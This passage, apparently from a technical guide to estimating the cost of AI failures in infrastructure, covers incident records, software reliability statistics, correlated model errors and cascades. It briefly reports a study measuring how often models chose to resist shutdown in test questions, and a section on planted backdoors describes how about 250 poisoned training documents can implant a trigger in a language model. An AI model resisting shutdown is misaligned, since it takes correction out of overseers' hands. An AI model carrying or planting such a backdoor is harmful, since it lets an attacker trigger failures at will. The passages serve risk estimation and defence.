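| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Software that stopped if a model's feature file was too long | Not stated | Change to database permissions | Bad file went to the whole network | Many websites, for about 3 hours | None from Cloudflare |
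| Waymo, December 2025 | Confirmation rule unsuited to a large fleet in a wide outage | Since early deployment | Power cut across a third of the city | Remote team and hotline overwhelmed | Over 1,500 cars | None; Local News Matters calls the help from first responders hard to cost |

The column on fallbacks is probably the most useful for an estimate. FirstEnergy's backup server took on the program that had already failed. CrowdStrike's checker expected 21 values, as the faulty rule type did, so it could not detect that the software supplied only 20. Waymo's remote team received requests from all over the blacked-out area at once. In each case the safeguard failed for a reason connected to the original failure. An analyst who assumes that the main system and its backup fail independently, and multiplies two small probabilities, can therefore get a figure that is far too low.

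The cases are less useful for estimating C. The published costs run from $460 million to $10 billion, but they measure one firm's trading loss, one airline's claim and the losses of an entire region, so their average would have no clear meaning. Each is better used to check an estimate for a similar event. If an analyst predicts that a two-day regional blackout would cost $50 million, the 2003 figures are a good reason to recheck the calculation.

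### What the record leaves out

People have heard of these six cases because they were severe, so an estimate of the average cost per failure based on them can be far too high. Suppose the AI systems in one sector have 1,000 failures a year. Of these, 990 cost $10,000 each and ten cost $50 million each, and newspapers report only the ten. The average cost of all the failures is about $510,000, but the average for the reported cases is $50 million, almost a hundred times as much.

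The error is largest when an analyst takes the failure rate and the cost per failure from different sources. Multiplying the 1,000 failures a year in the operators' internal logs by the $50 million cost per failure from the newspapers gives $50 billion a year, when the true figure is $510 million. Taking both numbers from the newspapers gives $500 million, which is only 2% too low. The public record can therefore give a fair estimate of a sector's total cost, as long as severe failures account for most of that cost and nearly all of them become public. The second condition is doubtful for failures that nobody outside the company can see.

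The same selection affects m, the share of failures that the fallback misses. The fallback failed in all six cases, but this is weak evidence that m is close to 1, because successful fallbacks rarely get a public investigation. If FirstEnergy's staff had noticed the frozen alarms at 14:20 and watched the lines by hand, there might have been no blackout and no international task force. To estimate m, an analyst needs the operator's own records of faults that staff caught in time.

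Even companies that publish detailed reports on their failures do so for only a few of them. The AWS website lists seven post-event summaries between August 2019 and October 2025, or about one a year. Five concern its Northern Virginia region. The list does not give the amount of computing in each region, and a failure in a busy region is more likely to affect enough customers to warrant a report, so the count does not show that the region is badly run.

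Almost all such accounts omit how much the system was used, so they don't give enough information to calculate a failure rate. The 2003 blackout is a partial exception. A manager at GE Energy, which made the XA/21, told The Register that the system had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. One failure in three million hours would be one in about 340 years at a single utility. GE had more than 100 customers for the system, so at that rate one of them would have encountered the bug every three or four years. But the manager was defending his company's testing, and most of those hours were presumably ordinary. The bug may be far more likely to occur when lines are failing and alarms arrive in bursts than this average suggests.

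The record also omits faults that never cause trouble. After the blackout, GE sent a patch to all its XA/21 customers, although the bug had appeared only at the Ohio utility. Each of the other utilities could have had the same latent fault for years without harm. If GE had not looked for the cause in Ohio, their copies would never have been counted. The record is therefore weak evidence of how many latent faults a typical system contains, though it can show what some of them did.

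Companies' own reports are also limited because the company may later face customers in court. CrowdStrike, AWS, Cloudflare and Waymo all explained in some detail what had gone wrong, but none published an estimate of what it had cost other people. Their explanations are credible because outside engineers can check parts of them. For the cost, an analyst will usually have to rely on customers, insurers or regulators, each of whom has a different reason to overestimate or underestimate it.

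### How much carries over to AI

No company or investigator traced the loss in any of the six cases to something a model had learned wrongly. Cloudflare's model contributed to the outage only because a program could not read the model's feature file. In San Francisco, the cars got through thousands of dark junctions, but the arrangements for helping them failed. The record is therefore good evidence about the ordinary software and staffing around an AI system, but it contains no comparable evidence on the cost of a model's own errors, such as a demand forecast that is 15% too low on the coldest night in twenty years.

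That could be because such failures are rare, or because they are hard to recognise. An investigator can find a race condition and reproduce it in a laboratory, as GE's engineers did about eight weeks after the blackout. But if a model gives one poor forecast during a storm, the investigator may blame the storm. Operators have also used learned models in critical roles for a much shorter time than ordinary software, so the worst combinations of fault and trigger may not have occurred yet.

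Public databases of AI incidents are another source of cases. Two of the best known are the non-profit AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both draw heavily on news reports, so they share the bias towards visible and dramatic events. They are more likely to include a fraud model that wrongly blocks payments for thousands of people than a bad forecast that an engineer ignores during a night shift.

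Editors of such databases also have to decide what counts as an AI incident, which is difficult for infrastructure failures. One editor could reasonably include the Cloudflare outage because the file that caused it belonged to a machine-learning system, while another could leave it out because the model itself worked. A search for "energy" or "transport" may return deepfakes of utility executives alongside equipment failures. Before using a count from one of these databases, an analyst should read the entries and keep only those where an AI system was helping to run the service.

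The remaining entries can still be useful as a list of things that go wrong, which the analyst can compare with the kinds of fault already in the estimate. They cannot be used to estimate r, because they do not record how many similar systems ran without an incident. For the same reason, a small number of infrastructure entries is not evidence that the risk is low. An operator that wants a rate has to collect its own figures on how long each AI system has run, how often it has failed, and how many of those failures its staff caught before customers noticed.

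## Estimating how likely a hidden fault is to cause a failure

An operator that keeps such records may find that its AI system has never failed. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, because the system may not have run long enough to encounter a trigger. Reliability engineers have several methods for estimating r, the rate at which events trigger faults, from a period without failures. They developed most of these methods for ordinary software, and each depends on assumptions that may not hold for an AI system.

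### Counting hours without a failure

The simplest method assumes that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per hour and that failures are independent of each other. The chance of running for n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn), where e is about 2.718. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the system would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once by now.

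The alarm software behind the 2003 blackout had run for more than three million hours before its bug appeared, according to a manager at the company that made it, who spoke to The Register. Three million hours without a failure puts the upper bound on the failure rate at one per million hours. At that rate, a single utility running the software day and night would see at most one failure in about 114 years. If 100 utilities did the same, they would together run it for 876,000 hours a year and could see up to about 0.9 failures a year.

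Working in years is often easier. After y years without a failure, the bound is 3/y failures a year, so a utility whose forecast has worked for one year can rule out only rates above three a year. To support the base case's figure of one trigger in 100 years, it would need 300 failure-free years. A hundred utilities could collect that in three years if they all ran the same version under similar conditions. If the log contains one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

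Estimating an expected cost requires an average failure rate, not an upper bound. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time n without failing should give it an even chance of running for at least that long again. Under the same assumptions, the average of the possible failure rates is 1/n. An analyst with no other evidence can therefore use 1/n as the central estimate and the upper bound, 3/n, as the high one.

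For a fault that only a rare event can trigger, tests under those conditions are more informative than hours in service. Ten years with mild winters add 87,600 hours to a demand forecasting model's record but provide almost no evidence of how it behaves at −17°C. The analyst can instead test the model on records from a colder region. If it handles 30 nights below −15°C correctly, the upper bound on its chance of failure is about 3/30, or 10%, for each such night. If nights that cold come once in 20 years, the failure rate from this kind of fault is at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years. Ten years in service without a failure would give a much weaker bound of 0.3 a year. However, the estimate from the 30 nights holds only if they resemble future cold nights, and it doesn't cover faults with other triggers.

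### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 examined the limits of this kind of evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

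Large fleets and long service lives help justify such strict targets. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Developers fix each bug they find, and "reliability growth" models extrapolate the resulting improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next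 failure rose less than fourfold.

Infrastructure operators often need much less than this. One trigger in 100 years is about 1.1 per million hours, which falls in the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. Their largest figures also come from systems that process ten inputs a second, and they accept that a slow system with fast tests, such as an hourly demand forecast, is a different case. To support a rate of one bad forecast in 876,000, or one a century, a utility needs about 2.6 million test forecasts without a bad one, which would take three days at a tenth of a second each.

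Finding enough inputs is the hard part. Those 2.6 million forecasts represent 300 years of weather and demand, so a utility with ten years of records has to simulate the rest. The result is then only as good as the simulation, which may omit the conditions that trigger the fault because its designers never thought of them. Testers also have to determine the correct answer for each input, which Butler and Finelli warn can take much longer than running the program.

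Engineers can instead deliberately make the trigger more common. The Register reported that GE's staff reproduced the 2003 alarm bug by inserting delays into the code while they fed it alarms. This is a good way to find a fault, but the failure rate in such a test is not the failure rate in service.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), a paper from Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

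Evidence from design reviews and similar products can also raise confidence, but only if it justifies a strong belief before testing begins. An analyst who wants a low estimate of the failure probability can choose a starting belief that produces one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) offers some protection against this. Its method considers a set of possible starting beliefs and reports the worst prediction of failure-free operation that any of them produces.

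### Thousands of years between failures

Some real faults are as rare as these calculations allow. Ed Adams traced the failure reports for nine widely used IBM products over several years and published the classic data in 1984. Cobb and Mills (1990) reproduce his figures in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, grouping the faults by how often a typical user would encounter each one.

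| Average time for one user to meet the fault | Share of faults fixed | Share of failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each cause a problem for a given user about once in 5,000 years. IBM could detect them only because it had so many customers. These rarest faults made up between 31% and 35% of the faults in every product.

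A typical user of a program with 100 faults, distributed as in Adams's data, would see about 0.84 failures a year. If the developers removed every fault except those in the two rarest groups, about 62 would remain, and together they would cause a failure about once in 40 years. An operator could run the program for a decade without a failure and reasonably conclude that it had almost no faults.

Cobb and Mills used the data to argue for tests that imitate ordinary use, which tend to find the common faults first. They calculated that such tests lengthen the time between failures 21 times as efficiently as tests designed to cover every path through the code. That is good advice if all failures cost about the same. In critical infrastructure they may not, and a fault that blacks out a region once in 5,000 years can contribute more to the expected cost than one that freezes a screen once a year.

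Adams's percentages describe mainframe software from decades ago, and they leave out faults that no customer encountered. They should apply better to the ordinary code around an AI model than to the model itself. A comparable table for learned models would be hard to make, because nobody can count a model's faults by counting repairs.

### A bound for faults nobody has found

Adams could measure how often individual faults caused failures after users had found them. Bishop and Bloomfield showed in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* how to put an upper bound on the failure rate from faults that are still hidden, without knowing how rarely each one causes a failure.

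Take a single fault that causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour, and assume that developers fix it the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate from then on is its own rate multiplied by that chance:

contribution = λ × e^(−λt)

A frequent fault has a high λ but has almost certainly shown itself already. A very rare one has probably survived but causes little trouble. The worst case lies in between, and calculus finds it by setting the slope of the contribution with respect to λ to zero:

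e^(−λt) − λt × e^(−λt) = 0, so λt = 1 and λ = 1/t

Putting λ = 1/t back into the first expression gives the maximum:

(1/t) × e^(−1) = 1/(e·t)

So after t hours one fault can add at most 1/(e·t) to the expected failure rate, whatever its own rate is. After 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, the figures for three possible faults look like this:

| Failures the fault causes per 10,000 hours | Chance it is still hidden | Expected contribution per 10,000 hours |
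|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |

For N faults, the bound is N/(e·t). A program that started with 10 faults and has run for 10,000 hours therefore has an expected failure rate of at most 10/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.00037 failures per hour, which is about 3.2 per year.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, because it is exact only if all ten faults have the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults' rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high. They also checked the bound against an experiment with three versions of a program that contained 31 distinct faults in total. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the minimum implied by the bound.

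The method assumes that inputs keep the same pattern, that fixing one fault does not affect the others, and that developers detect and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure. The third assumption is doubtful for a learned model, since engineers may blame a bad forecast on the weather. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for this by multiplying the bound by d, the number of failures a fault causes before anyone corrects it, which gives N × d/(e·t). With d = 20, the bound rises from 3.2 failures a year to 64.

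An analyst also needs a value for N. For ordinary code, N can be roughly estimated from program length, but a trained model has no natural number of faults. A forecast that goes wrong on cold nights, cold windy nights and cold public holidays could be counted as having one fault or three. Bishop and Bloomfield describe a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults, an extreme case that may be closer to a trained model. Testing and correcting such a program does not change its failure rate. Trained models probably do somewhat better, since retraining often removes many related errors at once, but their N is too uncertain to support much of a calculation.

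### When an update restarts the clock

According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, established reliability methods still apply to AI, but engineers have to reinterpret stress, repair and exposure. Repair is the hardest to fit into the methods above, because retraining can change a model's response to every input.

On the strictest reading, retraining resets n to zero. A utility that retrains its forecast every month never has more than a month of evidence about the version in use, so its 95% bound can never fall below 36 failures a year. The model may fail far less often than that, but a month of service is too short to show it. Bishop and Bloomfield expected updates to matter little in the long run, because each new fault also becomes less of a threat as operating hours accumulate. That holds if the program then runs for a long time without further changes, but many AI suppliers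 do not leave their models unchanged for that long.

Updates can also cause harm. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix something else. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

A supplier's good record with earlier updates is less reassuring than it seems. According to a formula from Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer with no other information. That chance is 9/10 after eight sound updates and 99/100 after 98. The formula assumes that every update is equally risky, so the estimate should be lower for a switch to a new kind of model.

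Before each version goes live, the operator can recover some of the lost evidence by testing it on the same large set of past cases, including the 30 cold nights. The operator can also run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks and examine every large difference between their outputs. These tests provide evidence about the new version, but only for the kinds of input they contain.

The inputs can change even if the model does not. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program that moves between separate modes of use, each with its own faults. When it enters a new mode, its relevant running time is effectively zero, so the bound jumps back up. They regard this as temporary because a program that cycles through the same modes will eventually have spent a long time in each. But a region that replaces gas boilers with heat pumps does not return to its earlier conditions. Its forecast keeps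 entering conditions in which it has no history, and the past ten winters become a little less relevant each year.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models make this estimate harder because they can answer the same question differently each time. A maintenance assistant might give safe advice 9,999 times and dangerous advice once in response to the same prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) made use of this variation. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would produce an unwanted output, called the elicitation probability. A query with a probability of one in a million looks harmless in an ordinary test, but measuring that probability gives more information than recording a pass.

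The team then looked at how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods and storms, suggests a regular pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2% and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore foresee a risk of the bad output at 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000 in which it never appeared. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test.

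Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. For these misuse forecasts, the figure was 86% when the method used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

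Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for an event that the test never produced, but it leaves a wide range for a cost estimate, because if r is ten times too low, so is the expected cost. The average error was a factor of about 50, which is larger than the 72% suggests and means that some of the misses were very large. An analyst who uses the method should allow for an error of at least a factor of ten in the final cost range.

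Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment on less hostile use. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned the model jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often it chose options such as resisting shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were accurate here too, with an average error of 0.05 in predicting the highest probability. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does at work.

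The most serious limitation for infrastructure is that the test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method predicts failures when the kinds of queries change. An operator could sample its own assistant's logs from an ordinary month and get a reasonable forecast for an ordinary year, but that forecast would not cover a storm that sets off many unfamiliar alarms. The predictions also covered at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the test set, while a popular model answers billions a day.

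The method does not directly fit a demand forecast that always returns the same number for the same input, because the forecast for a given input is either always right or always wrong. The analyst could instead apply similar statistics to the size of the errors, using the worst few errors in 1,000 forecasts to estimate the worst error in 100,000.

Measuring a very small probability by repeated sampling takes many samples, because a one-in-a-million output appears about once in a million attempts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem with rare-event sampling, which generally steers a simulation towards the outcome of interest and then corrects the result for the steering. Text is hard to steer in small steps because it consists of separate words, so the researchers work with the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it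 processes text. They present the resulting estimates as possible inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Better inputs would reduce one source of error in those forecasts, but the problem of changing queries would remain.

### Faults that somebody has planted

All the methods so far treat triggers as chance events. They fail for a hidden backdoor, because an attacker chooses the signal that triggers it. That signal almost never occurs in normal use, so a backdoored model can pass a million test queries. The bound calculated from those tests would be three failures per million, even though the attacker can trigger the fault at will.

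Attackers can plant such a fault by adding documents to the text a model learns from. Many researchers had assumed that attackers needed to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with different numbers of planted documents. The fault made a model produce nonsense after the signal and behave normally otherwise.

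About 250 documents were enough to plant the fault at every model size, while 100 were not. The number stayed roughly constant although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for the largest models the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they planted a different fault during fine-tuning, the later stage at which developers adapt a model to particular tasks. In one set of experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted fault, but the researchers could not say what determined how long it lasted.

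An analyst should therefore not lower the probability of a planted fault just because a model learned from more data. The experiment does not measure that probability, which also depends on whether anyone tries to plant a fault and whether the developer filters the training text. The models were small by current standards, and nonsense is easier to notice than a plausible but unsafe recommendation. Even so, the result is enough to show that clean test results alone do not justify setting the probability to zero.

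### How long a vulnerability stays hidden

If only ordinary use can reveal a fault, it stays hidden for an average of 1/λ hours, where λ is the hourly rate at which use triggers it. One of Adams's rarest faults would stay hidden for about 5,000 years with one user, or five years with 1,000 users. The faults behind the 2003 blackout, Knight Capital's loss and the CrowdStrike outage stayed hidden for five months to about eight years. None of these was an attack, but they show that several years without a failure is not unusual for a system with a hidden fault.

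Average lifetimes calculated from discovered faults are probably too short, because they leave out faults not yet found. A list compiled today would include a fault introduced in 2020 and found in 2023, but not one introduced on the same day that is still undiscovered.

People search for vulnerabilities, so the rate at which one is found depends on who is searching and how hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers would find an existing flaw at a rate of 0.05 a year and defenders at 0.15 a year. On average, someone will find it after 1/(0.05 + 0.15) = 5 years, and the chance that attackers find it first is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

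The effect of better search tools depends on who has them. If they double both rates, the flaw lasts only 2.5 years on average, but attackers still have a 25% chance of finding it first. If only the defenders' rate doubles, that chance falls to about 14%. A shorter average lifetime therefore does not necessarily mean a lower risk. Even when defenders find the flaw first, each operator remains open to attack until it installs the repair, and a utility that can interrupt its control system only twice a year may take months to do so.

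## Estimating how the cost grows as AI is used more deeply

The failure rates given so far describe one system or a fixed group of systems. Operators who find an AI system useful will probably run it for more hours, give it more authority and recommend it to neighbouring operators. The expected cost may then grow more slowly than use, at the same pace, or much faster. In the base case, the expected cost for ten utilities together is $160,000 a year. For a hundred utilities, it could be below $1.6 million or far above it, depending on how quickly engineers fix faults, how often updates add new ones, and how many systems fail at once.

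### When the cost levels off

Suppose that u utilities run the same forecasting system and that it contains one latent fault. Events trigger the fault at an average rate of λ per hour at each utility, independently of the others. The chance that it appears at least once within T hours is:

1 − e^(−uλT)

If λ is one per million hours, a single utility would encounter the fault about once every 114 years. The chance that at least one utility encounters it within a year (8,760 hours) is 8% for 10 utilities, 58% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000.

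The fault can cause only one failure if the supplier corrects it everywhere after the first. In the base case, an uncaught failure costs society $16 million and the engineers catch nine in ten failures, so each trigger costs $1.6 million on average. The expected cost of this fault therefore cannot exceed $1.6 million, however many utilities use the system.

Wider use mainly makes the failure happen sooner. If ten utilities used the system, the failure would occur after about 11 years on average, compared with about six weeks if 1,000 used it. The ten might avoid it altogether if they replaced the system after five years.

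This works only if someone recognises that the model caused the failure. If engineers blame the weather 19 times and correct the model after the 20th failure, the ceiling rises to $32 million. The triggers also have to come one at a time. In the CrowdStrike outage, one update crashed computers at many organisations before anyone could learn from the first crash.

### When the cost rises in proportion to use

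Updates raise the ceiling because they can replace old faults with new ones. Suppose the supplier retrains the model every month, and each version loses the previous version's fault but has an equally rare one of its own. Twelve versions a year can cause up to twelve failures. With v versions a year, the expected number of failures is:

v × (1 − e^(−uλT/v))

| Utilities | Expected cost per year, one fault and no updates | Expected cost per year, a new fault every month |
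|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.13 million | $0.14 million |
| 100 | $0.93 million | $1.35 million |
| 1,000 | $1.60 million | $9.9 million |

With 100 utilities, each version's fault has a 7% chance of appearing before the next version replaces it, so the supplier learns little and the cost keeps rising almost in proportion to use. With 1,000 utilities, about half the versions fail during their month, and the cost begins to rise more slowly. For a hosted model that its supplier updates often, it is reasonable to start by assuming that cost is proportional to use, although this slightly overstates the cost.

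Using the AI for more hours has the same effect as using it at more utilities, except on faults that only a rare event, such as a very cold night, can trigger. A cold night may also affect every utility in the region, in which case their failures are not independent.

### When joint failures make the cost rise faster

As in the example of the forty utilities, sharing a model does not change the expected cost if the losses simply add up. To see why, take 100 utilities, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year and a loss of $10 million if it does. Let X₁ be 1 if the first utility fails and 0 if it does not, and so on up to X₁₀₀. The total loss is $10 million × (X₁ + X₂ + … + X₁₀₀). The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms depend on each other:

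expected total loss = $10 million × (0.01 + 0.01 + … + 0.01) = $10 million

If all 100 utilities fail together, there is a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion, which also averages $10 million a year. Losses would then occur in only 1% of years, compared with about 63% if the utilities failed independently.

The expected cost rises only if failures that happen together cost more than the same failures would separately, as they may when neighbouring utilities are all short of power. Suppose k failures in the same year cost $10 million × k^1.5. One failure then costs $10 million, four cost $80 million and 100 cost $10 billion. If all 100 utilities always fail together, with a 1% chance each year, the expected cost is $100 million a year.

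For independent utilities, the analyst multiplies the probability of each number of failures by its cost and adds the results. With a 37% chance of one failure, 18% of two, 6% of three and about 2% of more than three, the expected cost is about $14 million. This estimate is a little high because it treats two failures in the same year as joint, although they may be months apart. If failures never overlapped, the expected cost would be $10 million.

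The exponent of 1.5 is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Exponent | Independent failures, per year | All fail together, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (losses add up) | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1.2 | $11 million | $25 million |
| 1.5 | $14 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $1 billion |

An analyst can get a rough exponent by asking engineers how much more a utility would lose if a neighbouring utility also failed. If they say 20% more, two failures together cost 2.4 times as much as one, so the exponent is about 1.26 (because 2^1.26 ≈ 2.4). Applying that exponent to 100 utilities is a guess, so the estimate should show the result for several exponents.

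In most groups of utilities, some failures would be shared and others separate. If a tenth of each utility's 1% risk comes from a shared fault and the rest from faults of its own, the expected cost at an exponent of 1.5 is about $22 million. The shared fault accounts for $10 million of this, although it causes only a tenth of each utility's failures.

### How often different models make the same mistake

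Buying different models helps utilities avoid joint failures only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined this using answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people probably share errors too.

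More accurate models shared more errors. On HELM, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often, while a shared company added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared company (7) or a shared underlying design (8). One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. An operator therefore cannot tell from the suppliers' names whether two models will fail separately.

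These percentages cannot be used directly in the joint-failure calculation, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. A utility needs to know how often both models are wrong at once, which it can estimate by running the two forecasts on past nights and counting the nights when both were wrong. If each forecast is badly wrong on 5% of nights and their errors are independent, both would be badly wrong on 0.25% of nights. If the utility finds that both were badly wrong on 2% of nights, joint errors are eight times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

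A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer to measuring joint decisions. Kim and colleagues had 20 simulated employers each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would receive no interview. When each employer ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is error. Similarly, a customer could be shut out of payments if every bank's fraud model blocked them.

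*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes similar results in programming, from an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with 12 models and 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and a majority vote of five programs gave less than half the improvement in reliability that independent errors would have allowed. For example, if five programs were each wrong 10% of the time, a majority would be wrong 0.9% of the time with independent errors, but more than 5% of the time with less than half of that improvement.

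Adding more models may not help much either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Unlike Kim and colleagues, it found that sharing a provider did not predict the harmful kind of correlation. When the market received adversarial information, tracking error (presumably the gap between price and underlying value) was five to seven times as large with language models taking part as with random noise alone.

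A standard formula shows why extra models reach a limit. If n models have equally variable errors and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers leaves this share of the original variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0.4, using five models leaves 52% of the variance, and using 100 still leaves 41%. Most of the reduction comes from the first few models, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 40%.

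Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would. The seven utilities that all bought the most accurate forecast are in that position.

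Demand forecasting models differ from the language models in these studies, so the percentages do not apply to them. But their forecasts may share errors simply because suppliers trained them on the same data. If every supplier used the same ten mild winters, for example, no model was trained on a night of −17°C.

### The Northern Virginia disconnection of July 2026

Systems can also fail together because their owners chose the same settings. On 22 July 2026, at 07:56, a wire pulled loose on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. The preliminary findings in Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, suggest that badly tightened bolts, a minor latent fault, had let the connection overheat. The line's protection worked as designed, disconnecting the line within about a twentieth of a second and then trying several times to reconnect it.

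Nearby data centres reacted to the disturbance by switching to their own backup power. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, this first removed 2,970 megawatts of demand. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which led more data centres to disconnect, removing another 1,099 megawatts. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of the demand on its system. That is slightly less than the sum of the two losses, perhaps because some data centres had already reconnected.

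It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, but it did not significantly affect the grid's reliability. Operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within 30. PJM did not put a cost on the event.

The data centres' power equipment disconnected them that morning, as its owners had set it to do. The data centres run AI among other services, but no AI model failed. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by an engineer who designs power systems for data centres, blames the industry's habit of copying reference designs from one campus to the next. Each setting protected its own building, but thousands of devices with nearly the same settings disconnected together.

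A smaller event in July 2024 shows how such a setting works. NERC's *Incident Review* explains that some data centres count voltage dips and typically switch to backup power after three in a minute, staying there until somebody reconnects them by hand. When a device failed on a power line, the line's automatic attempts to reconnect caused six dips in 82 seconds. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, of which about 1,260 dropped off at the third dip and did not return for hours. The counting rule and the reconnection schedule were each reasonable, but together they formed a latent fault that neither side could have found by testing its own equipment.

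In 2026, the first wave also followed several attempts to reconnect the line. This fits the same explanation, but the preliminary findings do not mention a counting rule. PJM thinks the settings were too sensitive to voltage changes.

Both events began with an ordinary line fault, but the second removed about two and a half times as much demand, most likely because more data centres were exposed. Losses can grow even if the triggers become no more frequent or severe.

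The event also gives a rough figure for what share of exposed systems can fail at once. Wharton's slides list maximum demands of 4,248 and 2,186 megawatts for the two clusters of data centres involved, so about 60% of their combined maximum disconnected. The share of the running load that disconnected was probably higher, because the clusters do not reach their maximums at the same time. An analyst could reasonably test a similar percentage for AI controllers that many operators have left on the same default settings. The 60% figure would be much weaker evidence for failures caused by errors that a model has learned.

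### How one failure causes others

The second wave in Virginia was a small cascade, because the first wave caused it. A branching model gives a simple estimate of how large a cascade will be. Suppose each failure causes σ (sigma) further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to σ failures in the next round, σ² in the round after that, and so on. The average total, S, including the first failure, is:

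S = 1 + σ + σ² + σ³ + …

Multiplying both sides by σ gives the same series without its first term, so σS = S − 1 and:

S = 1/(1 − σ), if σ is less than 1

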